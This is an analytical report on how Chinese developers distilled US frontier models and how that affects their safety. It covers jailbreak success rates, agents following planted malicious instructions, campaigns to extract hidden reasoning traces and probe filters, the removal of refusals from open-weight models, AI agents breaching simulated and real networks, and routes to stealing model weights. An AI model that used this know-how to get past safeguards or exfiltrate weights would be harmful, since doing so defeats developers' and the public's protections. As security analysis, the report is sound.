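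CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the weights themselves, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results. The US group included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

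DeepSeek's next generation did no better. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi models is more limited. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write software exploits or attack a simulated company network. The testers had switched off the US models' filters to measure their full abilities, so the assessment doesn't compare how readily the models refuse.

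These results show that some models said to be distilled have weak safeguards, but not that distillation weakened them. When Cisco tested DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, all 50 jailbreak attempts succeeded, according to SecurityWeek. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's training methods, including distillation, may have compromised the model's safety. Attempts succeeded only 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1, but 36% to 96% of the time against the other models in the comparison, so a high success rate evidently has other possible causes.

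It is also unclear to what extent each model is a copy. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had harvested outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained the base version of its V3 model only on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages happened to contain many answers from OpenAI's models.

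### Not inherited, or never added?

A distilled model could refuse too little because its teacher's safety behaviour didn't carry over, or because its developer did little safety training of its own. Separating these causes would require training the same base model twice, with the teacher's answers included in only one run and identical safety training afterwards in both. The published evaluations tested finished models, so they don't provide this comparison.

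There are still reasons to give the developer's choices more weight. Anthropic says the three companies mainly sought skills such as programming, reasoning and using software tools. Answers on those subjects contain few refusals, so little safety behaviour would have carried over in any case. But a developer can add refusals later with fairly little training data. Mou and colleagues, for instance, trained their safety adapter on only 4,000 examples.

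Chinese developers do add restrictions that matter to them. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A company that can teach a model to avoid one subject can teach it to avoid others, although making refusals hold up against jailbreaks is harder.

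Anthropic's post doesn't name Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, among the companies that copied Claude. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Kimi K3 showed a similar failure to refuse exploit tasks, so that weakness is poor evidence that a model is a copy.

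Anthropic's worry doesn't depend on the explanation, because a distilled model with dangerous abilities is dangerous if its developer adds few safeguards, whether or not anything was lost in copying. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. Putting more refusals into the teacher's answers would do little if the developer doesn't want them. A developer who wants a safe model can test it after distillation and train it again. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that evaluations of distilled models usually check only whether the student kept the teacher's skills, so even a careful developer could overlook the loss.

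## How large are real copying campaigns, and can they be blocked?

The largest copying campaign on public record involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in about three months, according to Anthropic. The company says new defences have since cut the data such campaigns collect by 90% to 99%, though what remains may still be enough to train on. Almost all the evidence about copying campaigns comes from the American companies that own the models, and outsiders can check very little of it.

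### How the campaigns grew

Anthropic published its first count in February 2026. It attributed over 16 million exchanges (a request and Claude's answer) to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

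In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below come from dividing each total by the length of the period:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
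| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Together these total about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February count. The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show which company was most active at a given time. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

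The companies also collected fewer new training examples than the number of exchanges suggests. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up text it had already taken from Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, which gave it real customers' questions as well as Claude's answers.

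Those customers apparently did not know their data was going to an American company. One of them, whom Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person and asked whether they were behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords.

In other ways the count is too low, because there are no totals for the remaining two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and those conversations would have looked like ordinary use at the time. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations from its users.

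The companies probably didn't need this much data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. A defence that only slows copying may therefore not prevent it.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February, Anthropic said it had identified the three developers with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

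If Anthropic describes its records accurately, they are good evidence of organised copying. The amount each company took is harder to determine, because several companies used the same proxy services. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the count, because the records contain private customer data and would show copiers how the company detects copying. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. These are reasons to look for other evidence, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

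OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign to extract model reasoning that OpenAI normally withholds. It was under way by the first week of July, and a rival company saw the same kind of campaign that month. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

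There is weaker evidence about what happened to the data afterwards. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three versions of its Qwen models. It doesn't explain how it knows, though some of the accused companies gave it an unusually good view of their work. SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Even if Anthropic is right, nobody has published a comparison showing how much worse Qwen would be without Claude's answers.

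### The US government's advisory

The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. StepFun isn't one of the seven companies Anthropic accused, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report.

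According to the advisory, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

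Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that it says DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the following month. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and updated it that May, so neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 can have contributed to it. DeepSeek kept updating V3 for the rest of the year, and the agencies may have combined sources for the later versions with sources for the originals, but the dates they give would still be wrong.

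The advisory also says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report says only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes, by Z.ai, failed. Moonshot may have taken data from Fable without Anthropic noticing or reporting it, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

These problems make the advisory a poor source on which model was trained on which, but they cast little doubt on the general finding, which Anthropic and OpenAI support with their own observations. The agencies may also have relied on the American companies' records, in which case the advisory adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

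### Is this just normal practice?

Neither of Anthropic's disclosures includes a response from the accused companies or from China's government. DeepSeek has said that any OpenAI answers in V3's base training data came from ordinary web pages. That is plausible, but it covers only pre-training, and deliberate distillation would normally come later.

Critics of the accusations point out that distillation is common. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article about the February disclosure, notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models was built on Google's Gemini. Anthropic and the US agencies accept that the technique is legitimate. Anthropic objects to covert, large-scale, unauthorised copying that relies on fake identities and stolen payment cards.

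The critics are right that using another model's answers doesn't by itself make a model stolen or even unusual. But that doesn't excuse the fake accounts or passing customers' private data to another company without telling them.

Interconnects also asks how much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models, which matters more for safety. If they gain a lot, blocking distillation would delay capable models with weak safeguards. Otherwise, those models would arrive at about the same time anyway. The disclosures count requests, which doesn't show how much the developers gained. Anthropic says that copying at this scale requires advanced chips, so the companies clearly have costs beyond buying the answers.

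### What the companies wanted

The campaigns mostly targeted skills that customers pay for. MiniMax targeted programming and using software tools. Moonshot targeted the same skills, plus data analysis, image understanding and the ability to operate a computer. Alibaba concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, including writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips.

The most valuable material was Claude's *reasoning trace*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A trace shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic had started to hide or summarise these traces, so the companies looked for ways around this. One of them sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and based a larger campaign on the few that worked.

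None of the disclosures lists safety training, safety data or the rules behind Claude's filters among the targets. This fits the companies' apparent aims, since an unpublished safety method would do little to improve a coding model. Someone could still have sought this information without being detected. Asking how Claude decides what to refuse would take far fewer requests than copying its programming skill, so systems designed to detect mass copying could easily miss it.

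Some of the data the companies collected could still contain information about Claude's alignment. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, to use the grades as rewards in training. Z.ai and Xiaomi also used Claude to judge the quality of text. A large set of grades reveals some of the grader's preferences, and a trace in which Claude considers a borderline request might show how it weighs the risks. But the campaigns mostly involved coding and similar work, where borderline requests are probably rare.

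Z.ai did directly seek a dangerous skill, hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and used American models to solve them. It first tried Claude Fable, but Anthropic's cybersecurity filters made the results worse, so its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which did most of the solving. Anthropic says the employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

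This is the clearest public case of an original model's safeguards limiting what a copy could learn from it. Filters can't protect general reasoning this way, because almost every useful answer contains some. Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers hardly mention either subject.

### The new defences

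In October 2026, Anthropic announced stronger defences that concentrate on reasoning traces. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an experiment that explains this focus. Anthropic trained one student model on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the second scored 71.8%.

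A gap of 8.6 points is substantial, but the student that saw only summaries still did well. How much protection summarising gave depends on how well the student could program beforehand. If it started at 70%, summarising removed most of the benefit of copying, but if it started at 40%, the student still got most of that benefit.

The defences work in several ways:

- **Restricted access to reasoning.** Claude gives customers summaries in place of its full reasoning. On some newer models, API accounts created after August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, because attackers used such edits to expose it. According to Anthropic's help pages, several models also let only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, use it again. This makes stolen conversations less useful once Anthropic has banned the original account.
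- **Classifiers.** These filters block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- **Bans and identity checks.** Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. It tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together, since proxy services quickly replace accounts that it bans one at a time. It can also require suspicious users to prove who they are.
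- **Charges and limits.** Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get lower usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate filters block, so failed attempts cost money.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these methods reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) is more precise, quoting the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The claim is therefore about reasoning, and distillers may still be collecting many ordinary answers.

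A cut of that size would leave a campaign as large as Alibaba's with the equivalent of 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the fall in reasoning tokens, not exchanges. Even the lower number is ten times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The figure also excludes any copying that Anthropic failed to detect.

OpenAI reports an even larger improvement. *Combatting adversarial distillation* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a combination of model training, filters, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an internal test in which attackers trying to extract a model's earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model resists the attacks OpenAI tried, but real attackers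 will look for others, as they did after Anthropic's earlier restrictions.

Hiding the exact reasoning may also matter less when the attacker has the resources to train the copy further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that seem to work immediately after distillation fail once the copy goes through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment, students trained on exact reasoning still outperformed those trained on summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning, but a large AI company would do much more. The fall in collected data doesn't show how well the new defences would hold up against that kind of attack, because it doesn't measure how good the attackers' models eventually became.

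### The cost to everyone else

These defenses also affect legitimate customers. At an error rate just under 0.1%, a business that sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked and would still have to pay for them. Some developers have had to change their software because they can no longer edit conversations freely. When Claude can't reuse reasoning from an unlinked account, its next reply may also be slower and use more tokens.

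O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent works on its own for a long time, the first sign of trouble often appears in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning could let a harmful mistake continue for longer. Restrictions meant to prevent unsafe copies therefore also make it harder for outsiders to supervise the original model. The companies can still read the full traces, and summaries may be enough to catch obvious problems, but customers can't tell what a summary left out.

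Blocking copiers also costs AI companies money, because the copiers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has turned away requests amounting to trillions of tokens and given up meaningful revenue. Blocking can annoy legitimate users too.

That makes it hard for one company to solve the problem alone. Anthropic warns that copiers will move to whichever model has the weakest protection, as Z.ai's employees did when Fable's filters got in their way. The US agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. This could harm an innocent customer who doesn't know the answers are worse.

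None of these measures applies to open-weight models, which anyone can query without an account. The advisory lists one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, among those that Moonshot used.

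## Which route to an unaligned model is cheapest?

Downloading an open-weight model is the cheapest route for almost anyone who wants an unaligned one. Most estimates put the best open models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so the harder routes make sense only for someone who needs the newest abilities.

Some costs in the table are for a much smaller job, because the cost of copying a whole frontier model that way is unknown.

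| Route | Access needed | Best public figure for cost or effort | Capability obtained | Does safety behaviour come along? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights from hardware | A probe beside the chip | Ten days of recording for 9,564 weights of an image network; whole language model: no figure, never done | None so far | It would, with a full copy |
| Query-based extraction | An account on a service that returns scores | $12 for the last layer of a small OpenAI model; whole model: no figure, never done | None so far | No |
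| Distillation | Customer accounts and a model to train | $12 for a narrow medical copy; over 151 million exchanges in the largest known campaign, total cost unknown | Selected skills | Only what the collected answers show |
| Stealing the weight files | Entry to the systems that store them | $168 to compromise a simulated company network; unknown for a lab's weights | Everything the model can do | Yes, except for filters on the lab's servers |
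| Starting from an open-weight model | An internet connection and rented chips | Free to download; $1 to $46 for one long hacking test | Roughly that of closed models four to eight months older | Yes, but it doesn't last |

The first two routes look cheap only because the attacker gets so little of the model. The query method can't get past the last layer, however much the attacker spends, and hardware attacks get harder with depth. The last layer of Llama 65B holds about 0.4% of the weights, but for these reasons multiplying its $12 price by 250 to get $3,000 doesn't give the price of a whole model.

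Distillation produces a working model, but it has to start from an existing one. The $12 medical copy began as Llama 3, which Meta had already paid to train and then released for free. A small distiller is therefore taking the open-weight route and adding one or two skills. A company with its own base model can do much more with distillation, but it also needs the chips and staff to train that model.

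### Starting from an open-weight model

Further training can weaken an open-weight model's refusals, often easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the protections that depend on controlling access, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. A release can't be undone, because people keep and share their copies.

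AISI tested two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their safeguards barely hindered hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, mostly reverse engineering, but it didn't keep refusing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safety. Someone who wants an unaligned model has less work to do if they start from one with weak safeguards.

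These models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt to break into one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures don't account for how far each model got. A fairer comparison, limited to tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, puts the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Opus.

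A criminal has little reason to steal a better model when a free, open one can already do serious damage. Researchers at Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*.

### How far behind are open models?

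The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the test. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it trailed the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

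Estimates disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A model may have seen public questions in training, which would make it look better than it is, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for new problems.

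In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it did about as well as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it has fewer networks than short tasks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Epoch used different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap grew over the summer.

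The strongest case that the gap has closed is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps, in tests by Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for general text on Arena, at a 40% lower cost. Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index, only five points below Fable 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP.

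On hacking tests, however, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent closed models. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is uncertain because its hosting setup limited the agencies to a selection of tests, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

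In the second half of 2026, Kimi K3 still lagged in the abilities that would make an unaligned copy dangerous, though it may well have caught up at writing web pages.

The gap hasn't shrunk steadily either. The best American and Chinese models were about 26 points apart in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 by November 2025, according to SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's chart. This compares countries rather than open and closed models, though most of the leading open models in these comparisons are Chinese.

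### Safeguards that survive release

A developer who wants an open model to stay safe has to build the protection into the weights. The most promising method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Safety training only teaches a model to withhold dangerous information, whereas someone who retrains a model that never learned it has to supply that information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By the team's measure, they were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods that modify a finished model. The filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

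However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who can't find or recognise the right documents. It also makes retraining harder but not impossible, since an attacker with enough relevant text could presumably teach the model what the developer left out. The models were also small, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from general science.

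Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove papers about making pathogens more dangerous and still have a good general assistant. The knowledge behind a software exploit overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which most customers want to pay for. Anthropic's research on confining dual-use knowledge to separate modules could eventually help if a developer deleted the dangerous modules before releasing a model.

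AISI judged in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk. Better techniques also can't stop an attacker from choosing a different open model, so strong safeguards in one model achieve little while a similar model without them is free to download. Safeguards help most if every developer near the open frontier adopts them.

Closed labs could also benefit from filtering. Someone who stole a filtered model would get less knowledge of dangerous subjects, even if they later removed its refusals.

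### Stealing the weight files

Stealing a frontier model's weights is the only one of these routes that would give an attacker its full capabilities. Two events in late 2026 show that breaking into ordinary company networks is becoming cheap, but neither involved stealing weights.

The first was a test by AISI, which builds simulated networks to measure how well models can attack them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network with a planted way in. AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted weakness. It took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports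 that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models devised and tested their own ideas for getting in and built tools as needed. AISI hadn't seen this in its networks before.

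The $168 figure is not the price of a frontier model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test's limits. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have avoided detection. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an earlier attacker had already gained a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

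The models had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't have sent anything out. That matters because a thief has to move the weights out of the building, or at least out of the network, and defenders can look for such a large transfer. At 16 bits each, even GPT-3's 175 billion weights would fill 350 gigabytes. Stealing a password or a set of research notes doesn't require moving nearly as much data.

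The biggest problem for a would-be thief is that AISI ran the models with their hacking safeguards switched off. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security specialists, and monitors how they use it. Anyone else would need a jailbreak that held for hours, or another model that was as good at hacking and had no working safeguards. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 followed the same path as a leading closed model up to step 11 of the 32 in The Last Ones, then stalled. An attacker without special access would therefore already have needed an unaligned frontier model to get this kind of help with stealing one.

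That protection is temporary if open models keep improving at their present rate. AISI also describes its results as a minimum, since the models can probably do more than one test shows. The test is good evidence that we can no longer assume a well-designed but unmonitored network is safe, though it tells us little about a lab whose staff monitor its network and isolate its weights from its other systems.

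The second event involved a real AI company, Anthropic. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through outside companies' software for tasks such as sales and human resources. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security.

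Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of business systems, but said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Washington Post*'s coverage.

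Cathedral thinks this shows that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced organisations, while Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and didn't disclose everything it had done. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the *Post*. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

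The intrusion is weak evidence either way about how secure the weights are. Anthropic kept them out of reach of people who had got into its business systems, as separate storage is meant to do. But Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so the agents may not have tried to go further. A hostile intruder could have used the same access to impersonate staff or learn who was in charge of the weights, and Cathedral's exercise didn't test how far that would get them.

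The intrusion is more worrying as a possible leak of know-how. Staff discuss models in messages and meetings, so an intruder may learn about safety training long before getting near the weights. The public accounts don't show whether any of the messages Cathedral saw were about safety.

### Different attackers, different routes

For a criminal, using an open-weight model is by far the best route. It costs almost nothing, requires no crime other than the one the model is used for, and involves no account that a lab could ban. Running a stolen frontier model would take expensive chips that most criminals don't have. A criminal might still steal weights to sell them or demand a ransom, since neither requires running the model.

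A rival company would usually choose distillation because it already has a base model, chips and engineers, and wants particular skills that customers will pay for. Several companies made this choice in their 2026 campaigns against Claude. Stolen weights would give a rival more, but releasing a product based on them would be risky, since the original lab might recognise its model.

Such a company may produce an unaligned model through distillation without trying to, and if it publishes the weights, anyone, including criminals, can download the model for free. Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, has released Kimi K3's weights. It is unknown how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude, and SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't distinguish copied progress from a company's own engineering.

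A state has the strongest reason to steal the files, because it may want hacking abilities that no open model has. It can also recruit insiders, wait for years and pay for the chips to run the stolen model. RAND designed its highest security level with such attackers in mind. A state could also steal models that a lab has trained but not yet released, or versions made for internal testing with fewer safeguards. Distillation can't copy either of those, because the lab doesn't sell access to them.

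Reading weights from hardware ranks last for all three, since anyone who can place probes inside a lab's servers already has nearly the access needed to copy the weight files. It would rank higher only if someone found a way to read an entire large model from outside the machine, or if a lab put secret models into devices people could take home.

### What a leak is worth

A leaked closed model is more valuable the more it outperforms open models. If open models were equally good, a thief would gain nothing over downloading one for free.

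The gap also limits how long a stolen model stays valuable. If open models trail closed ones by six months, a thief who steals a closed model on its release day has about six months before anyone can download something as good. Stealing it four months after release leaves about two months, while stealing it three months before release gives the thief about nine. This longer lead is one reason unreleased models are attractive targets.

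A lag measured in months can understate the difference in hacking ability when progress is fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra was solving it every time. Over that period, a six-month lag was the difference between being unable to break into a hardened network and doing so reliably. The same lag mattered less when hacking ability was improving slowly.

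A wide gap between closed and open models still helps defenders. AISI describes it as time to prepare, because security teams can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models with similar abilities arrive. If one of those closed models were leaked or stolen, defenders would lose that head start, at least against whoever had it.

Labs' defences against distillation can therefore make stealing model weights more attractive. If copying has helped open models keep up, blocking it should widen the gap, and a rival or state that can no longer collect Claude's reasoning through fake accounts would have more reason to steal the weights. This doesn't justify allowing the copying, but a lab that blocks it should expect more attempted thefts.

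## What does the evidence imply for security levels?

Judging by published attacks, AI companies have little reason to prioritise protecting model weights in guarded data centres from being read through hardware signals, unless they need to keep out state attackers. These signals are a bigger threat to encryption keys, which are billions of times smaller than a model, and to secret models on devices that customers take home.

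### RAND's five levels

The security levels come from a study by RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to military takeover, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each class has a matching security level, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. These are the measures that bear on hardware leaks and queries:

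| Level | Attackers it should stop | Against hardware leaks | Against extraction through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specific | None specific |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | None specific | Secret text placed before each prompt |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No machines shared with other organisations; regular sweeps for unauthorised devices | Limits on queries per account; blocking of suspected copying |
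| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | A separate room, away from windows and thin walls; no phones or laptops nearby; confidential computing | Small random changes to outputs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equal to that of top-secret facilities; noise and delays on outside connections | Running time that doesn't depend on the weights |

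The full lists are much longer and mostly cover ordinary matters such as passwords, software updates and staff access. RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, since a state can probably break through several of them.

RAND scored each attack's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it protects against. Protection against radio emissions first appears at SL4, which suggests RAND considered these emissions a risk mainly when the attacker is a state. This is only a rough inference, because RAND also adjusted the levels after further discussion with the experts.

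Even a high score wouldn't mean that an attacker could read the weights. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought a thief closer to the weights, and it assumed the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 defences.

The experts disagreed widely about side channels. Their views on extracting a model through queries ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Research since then doesn't support the view that it is very easy. Zheng, Chen and Dong extracted a small transformer block in 2026, but only under laboratory conditions.

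The secret text at SL2 now looks like a weak defense. RAND suggested it to limit an attacker's control over a model's output, and advised changing it if it leaked. Customers have since recovered at least the gist of many system prompts by asking the models for them. RAND did warn that its AI-specific measures were less reliable than its other measures.

### Keys are easier to steal than weights

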